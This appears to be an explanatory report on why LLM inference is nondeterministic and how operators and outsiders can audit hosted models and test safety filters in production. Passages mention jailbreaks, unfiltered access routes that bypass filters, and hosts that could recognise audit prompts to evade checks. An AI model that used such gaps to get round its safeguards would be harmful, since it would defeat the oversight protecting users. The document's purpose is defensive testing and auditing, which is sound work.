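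The prompt can also change unintentionally. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so test runs on different days used different prompts. As a result, up to 37.6% of the prompts seemed to give different answers on different chips. The changed date, rather than the chips, caused these differences, so the researchers used a fixed date in all their reported tests.

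### Why identical requests get different answers

At a temperature of zero, an engine always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same request should always get the same reply. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, tested this by asking a large Qwen model about Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The model gave 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

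Thinking Machines Lab found that replies to the same prompt vary mainly because the number of other requests on the server changes. Engineers had often blamed the chip's many processors, which may finish their work in a different order each time. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain the effect of other requests with a sum of four numbers. When a request is alone, the chip may split the sum between two processors and compute (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). In a larger batch, one processor may add all four numbers in turn. Rounding can make the two totals differ slightly, which is enough to change the reply when two tokens are almost equally likely.

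In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) got identical results from unmodified engines by fixing the hardware, software and batch size, except with a few compressed models whose kernels added numbers in an unpredictable order. Changing how many other requests shared the batch often altered the results, but changing their text never did, so this variation is not a leak between customers. Finding faults in shared state takes a different kind of test, such as GRIEF.

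Normal variation in a server's answers can hide a bug. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on an SGLang server, and its answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems changed. If that count varies by about six (√33) between runs, nobody would notice a bug that changed five more answers. On an engine that gives the same output every time for the same input, each of those five changes would need an explanation.

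Variation also makes complaints hard to investigate, because an engineer who resends a customer's prompt cannot recreate the batch it was in. A compiler bug that affected Anthropic in 2025 appeared only at some batch sizes. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) cites bugs of this type as one reason to build engines with repeatable outputs. Thinking Machines Lab warns against loosening a failing test on the grounds that the model is random anyway.

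### The cost of repeatable answers

To remove the variation, an engine has to add numbers in the same order at every batch size, which rules out some methods that make chips fast. In Thinking Machines Lab's first demonstration, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang's developers built on that work, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the slowdown in their version at about 34%.

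Making output repeatable can slow larger models much more. Xin and colleagues ran a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 30 billion, each on four chips. Each token took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long in SGLang's repeatable mode as in its normal mode, and 2.8 to 10.3 times as long in vLLM's. Repeatable requests can also slow the service for customers who did not ask for repeatability. When one of eleven requests in Gond and colleagues' test needed a repeatable answer, the server's total output fell from 931 to about 415 tokens per second.

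Newer methods slow the system down less. Xin and colleagues keep the fast kernels but choose in advance which ones the engine will use, and their system takes only 4 to 17 percent longer than normal. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also reports minimal overhead, using kernels its developers designed for the purpose. Given these figures, the slowdown is a poor reason for a large company to do without repeatability, at least on its test servers.

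However, an engine can pass a repeatability test while giving the same wrong answer every time. If a company uses repeatable kernels only for testing, the tests never run the kernels its customers depend on. Most of these methods also do not guarantee the same answer on different kinds of chip. Cooper and colleagues achieved exact agreement across three NVIDIA chips, but only for one part of the computation, the linear layers.

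Cankaya proposes keeping the normal kernels and recording the batch size at each step, which adds one number to the log. Someone who knows the hardware and software versions can then repeat the computation exactly. Xin and colleagues point out that rounding also depends on how the cache and scheduler divide a prompt, so a busy service may need to record that too. This still looks like the better approach for investigating faults, because it tests the code that customers use.

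### Comparing a live service with a reference

When a model's weights are public, an outsider can run them and compare the replies with those from a commercial host. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to both and collect several replies to each. They score the similarity of two replies by counting the positions where the text matches, then compute

*D* = *S*(reference, reference) + *S*(host, host) − 2*S*(reference, host),

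where *S* is the average similarity between replies from the two sources in brackets. If the host runs the same model, its replies should resemble the reference replies as much as those resemble one another, and *D* should be close to zero. The researchers find out how large *D* can get by chance by repeating the calculation with samples that all come from the reference.

In the summer of 2024, "Model Equality Testing" tested 31 Llama services from nine companies, for less than a dollar per test, and found that 11 gave detectably different outputs from Meta's published weights. Some of the 11 differed more than an entirely different model would have. Co-author Percy Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose services all passed, but he disclosed this, and the team did not share its results with any of the companies before publication.

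A failed test does not prove that a host is dishonest, or that its answers are worse. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the method detected quantisation of a smaller model less than 20% of the time. It also found large differences between copies of the same model at reputable hosts, and concluded that different engines can produce false results. An operator may still want to know about those differences, because an engine can change a model's behaviour as much as quantisation can.

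A dishonest host might also recognise unusual test prompts and send only those to the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) treats resistance to this trick as a requirement for any audit. Its test takes one reply per prompt from the host and ranks it among several replies from the reference model. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly.

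Outsiders who lack reference weights for a closed model can still compare a service with its own past behaviour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" and ask for one token, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate, so the researchers compare averages from before and after a given time. They checked 189 services hourly for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. They had no independent record against which to check these suspected changes. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not give details.

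In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report that only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter reveal token probabilities. To detect changes without these probabilities, they search for prompts where two tokens are almost tied as the most likely next token, because even a slight change to the model then tips the result towards one of them. Over 23 days they found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of these changes: the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one.

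### Moonshot's checks of outside hosts

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, publishes the models' weights and also sells access to the models. After users complained of odd benchmark scores, the company found that many had chosen the wrong sampling settings. It also found that results from outside hosts often differed from its own.

In the first check that Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* describes, a tester replays a fixed set of conversations and compares the host's decisions to call a tool with those of Moonshot's own service. The tester also counts how many of the calls have a valid format. In November 2025, Moonshot's service made 1,958 calls, its faster version made 1,984, and the host Fireworks made 1,703. All of these calls had a valid format, so checking the format alone would have missed that Fireworks made 13% fewer calls than Moonshot's service.

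Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader version, released with Kimi K2.6. It first checks that the host enforces the right sampling settings. Two image tests check for faults in image handling, and a mathematics test with very long answers checks for cache bugs and damage from quantisation. The suite also includes the tool-call check and a programming test. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each.

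| Method | Replies needed | Reported detection | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | About 10 to each of 25 prompts | Median of 77.4% for quantised or watermarked models, with 5% false alarms | Small changes of number format |
| Token probabilities (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) | 10 single tokens before and 10 after | 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect | Services that hide probabilities, and changes that affect only later tokens |
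| Near-tied prompts (Chauvin and colleagues, 2026) | 3 to each of 5 prompts, after 50 reference replies to each | 0.90 on the same scale | Services that hide the model's reasoning, and faults in a small share of requests |
| Tool-call check (Moonshot AI) | 2,000 in the version packaged by EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* | No rate published | Faults that leave tool calls unchanged |

Moonshot competes with the hosts it grades, so it stands to gain if they do badly. Publishing the tool-call test reduces this problem because hosts can run it and dispute the results. But hosts can also easily recognise public test prompts.

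None of Moonshot's tests measures whether a host's copy of Kimi still refuses dangerous requests. Adding a few hundred such requests would take little time compared with the 15 hours the other tests take. A host that quantised the model would then learn whether doing so had changed its refusals.

### Testing safeguards while they are in use

A safety test of a live service has to send requests along the same path as a customer's, through the login, gateway, filter and log. Operators can run such a test continuously by sending harmless messages that the filter should block, but the messages need to cover every route to the model, including staff and contractor accounts.

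Frequent testing matters because a safeguard does not protect anyone between failing and being repaired. Scheinert and colleagues give the standard formula for the share of time a component works:

average time between failures / (average time between failures + average time to repair).

Suppose a filter runs for 300 days on average before something breaks it. The filter works 99.7% of the time if the operator finds and repairs each fault within a day, but 91% of the time if that takes 30 days.

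Gradual release limits the damage from a bad change by sending only a small share of traffic to the new version at first. It reveals crashes quickly but is poor at detecting rare harms. Suppose a service gets a million requests a day, one in 10,000 of them harmful, and sends 1% to a new version. The new version will receive about one harmful request a day. If its filter misses 3% of harmful requests and the old one missed 1%, detecting the difference from real traffic would take years. Sending about 900 harmful test messages to each version would probably reveal it in an afternoon. The trial servers also need a normal load, since some faults appear only at certain batch sizes.

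Planted messages show whether a safeguard is working now. To learn what happens when it breaks, engineers can break it deliberately on a copy of the service. They might stop the filter, delay its answer beyond the time limit, make it return nonsense or fill the disk that holds the log. After each fault, they send planted messages and check whether any reach the model and whether an alarm reaches a person. They should check again during recovery, because a filter that restarts may let a queue of waiting requests through unchecked. Scheinert and colleagues caused faults deliberately only to compare diagnosis tools, so their results do not show how often safeguards block requests when they fail.

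A test of this kind may reveal that a filter fails closed too often. A filter that answers in two seconds on a quiet server may exceed a ten-second limit during the busiest hour and block everyone. Giving the filter more computing power is a better remedy than letting requests through after a timeout, which the operator will be tempted to do.

Companies also pay outsiders to report flaws. These testers do not share the engineers' assumptions, but they can test only what they can reach. If a programme rewards only prompts that get past a filter, testers have little reason to look for a route where the filter does not run. People testing Claude through the public service could not have found the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms. A company could give some testers accounts on its less public routes and pay as much for an unfiltered route as for a successful jailbreak.

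When a programme receives no reports, the system's safeguards may be good or the testers may be inactive. To tell which, a company can plant known gaps in a test copy of the system. If testers find eight of ten planted gaps, they probably find most gaps of that type, though ten is too few for a precise rate.

Customers or outsiders, not planned tests, revealed the Copilot faults and the contractors' access to Mythos Preview. A tester could have found the Copilot email fault in a day by planting a labelled email in the Drafts folder.

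### Who can run these tests?

Outsiders can report what they find without asking the company's permission, but they see only what the interface returns. They often cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or a filter, so a broken filter may go unnoticed while the model still refuses. Companies can also change the interface. In September 2025, the team tracking token probabilities found that OpenAI had begun to require at least 16 tokens of output from some models accessed through OpenRouter, which makes one-token tests more expensive. The researchers do not say that OpenAI did this to prevent audits.

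Engineers inside a company can test each server and each safeguard separately. Privacy rules may stop them from reading customers' conversations, as happened at Anthropic in 2025, but they can read planted test messages in full because these contain no private data. Commercial pressure is harder to avoid, because an inference engine with repeatable outputs is slower, a filter that blocks requests when it breaks turns customers away, and a failed test can delay a launch.

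An auditor with access to a company's records could combine some of the advantages of both. Cankaya designed his method for countries that do not trust each other and want to check each other's claims about chip use. A government institute could use the same kind of record to rerun a random sample of a company's requests. It would need the weights and the prompts, so it would probably have to work on the company's premises and use planted requests where it could. If the rerun replies matched the recorded ones exactly, that would confirm that the stated model and software produced them, but not that the replies were safe or that the company had recorded every request.

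### What published incidents add

A good account of one failure gives other operators something specific to test. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer used Moonshot's tool-call check to debug Kimi K2 on vLLM. Users needed a version of the model with an updated chat template, so anyone with an older copy could learn from the article what to replace.

A public account of a fault is most useful if it gives the share of requests affected, how long the fault lasted, and which tests failed to detect it. Others can then work out whether their own methods would have done better.

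Anthropic's 2025 routing fault affected 16% of requests in its worst hour, and the monitor based on near-tied prompts would probably have missed it even then. The monitor measures change on a scale from 0, for identical behaviour, to 1, for no overlap. It reports a change only if the average rises above 0.5 and stays there for at least four days, but a fault that affects 16% of requests can move the true value by at most 0.16. Sticky routing would have made detection harder, since a tester's account might never have reached a bad server. Anthropic could have sent the same prompts directly to each group of servers. The faulty group would have stood out because all of its replies would have come from the wrong set-up.
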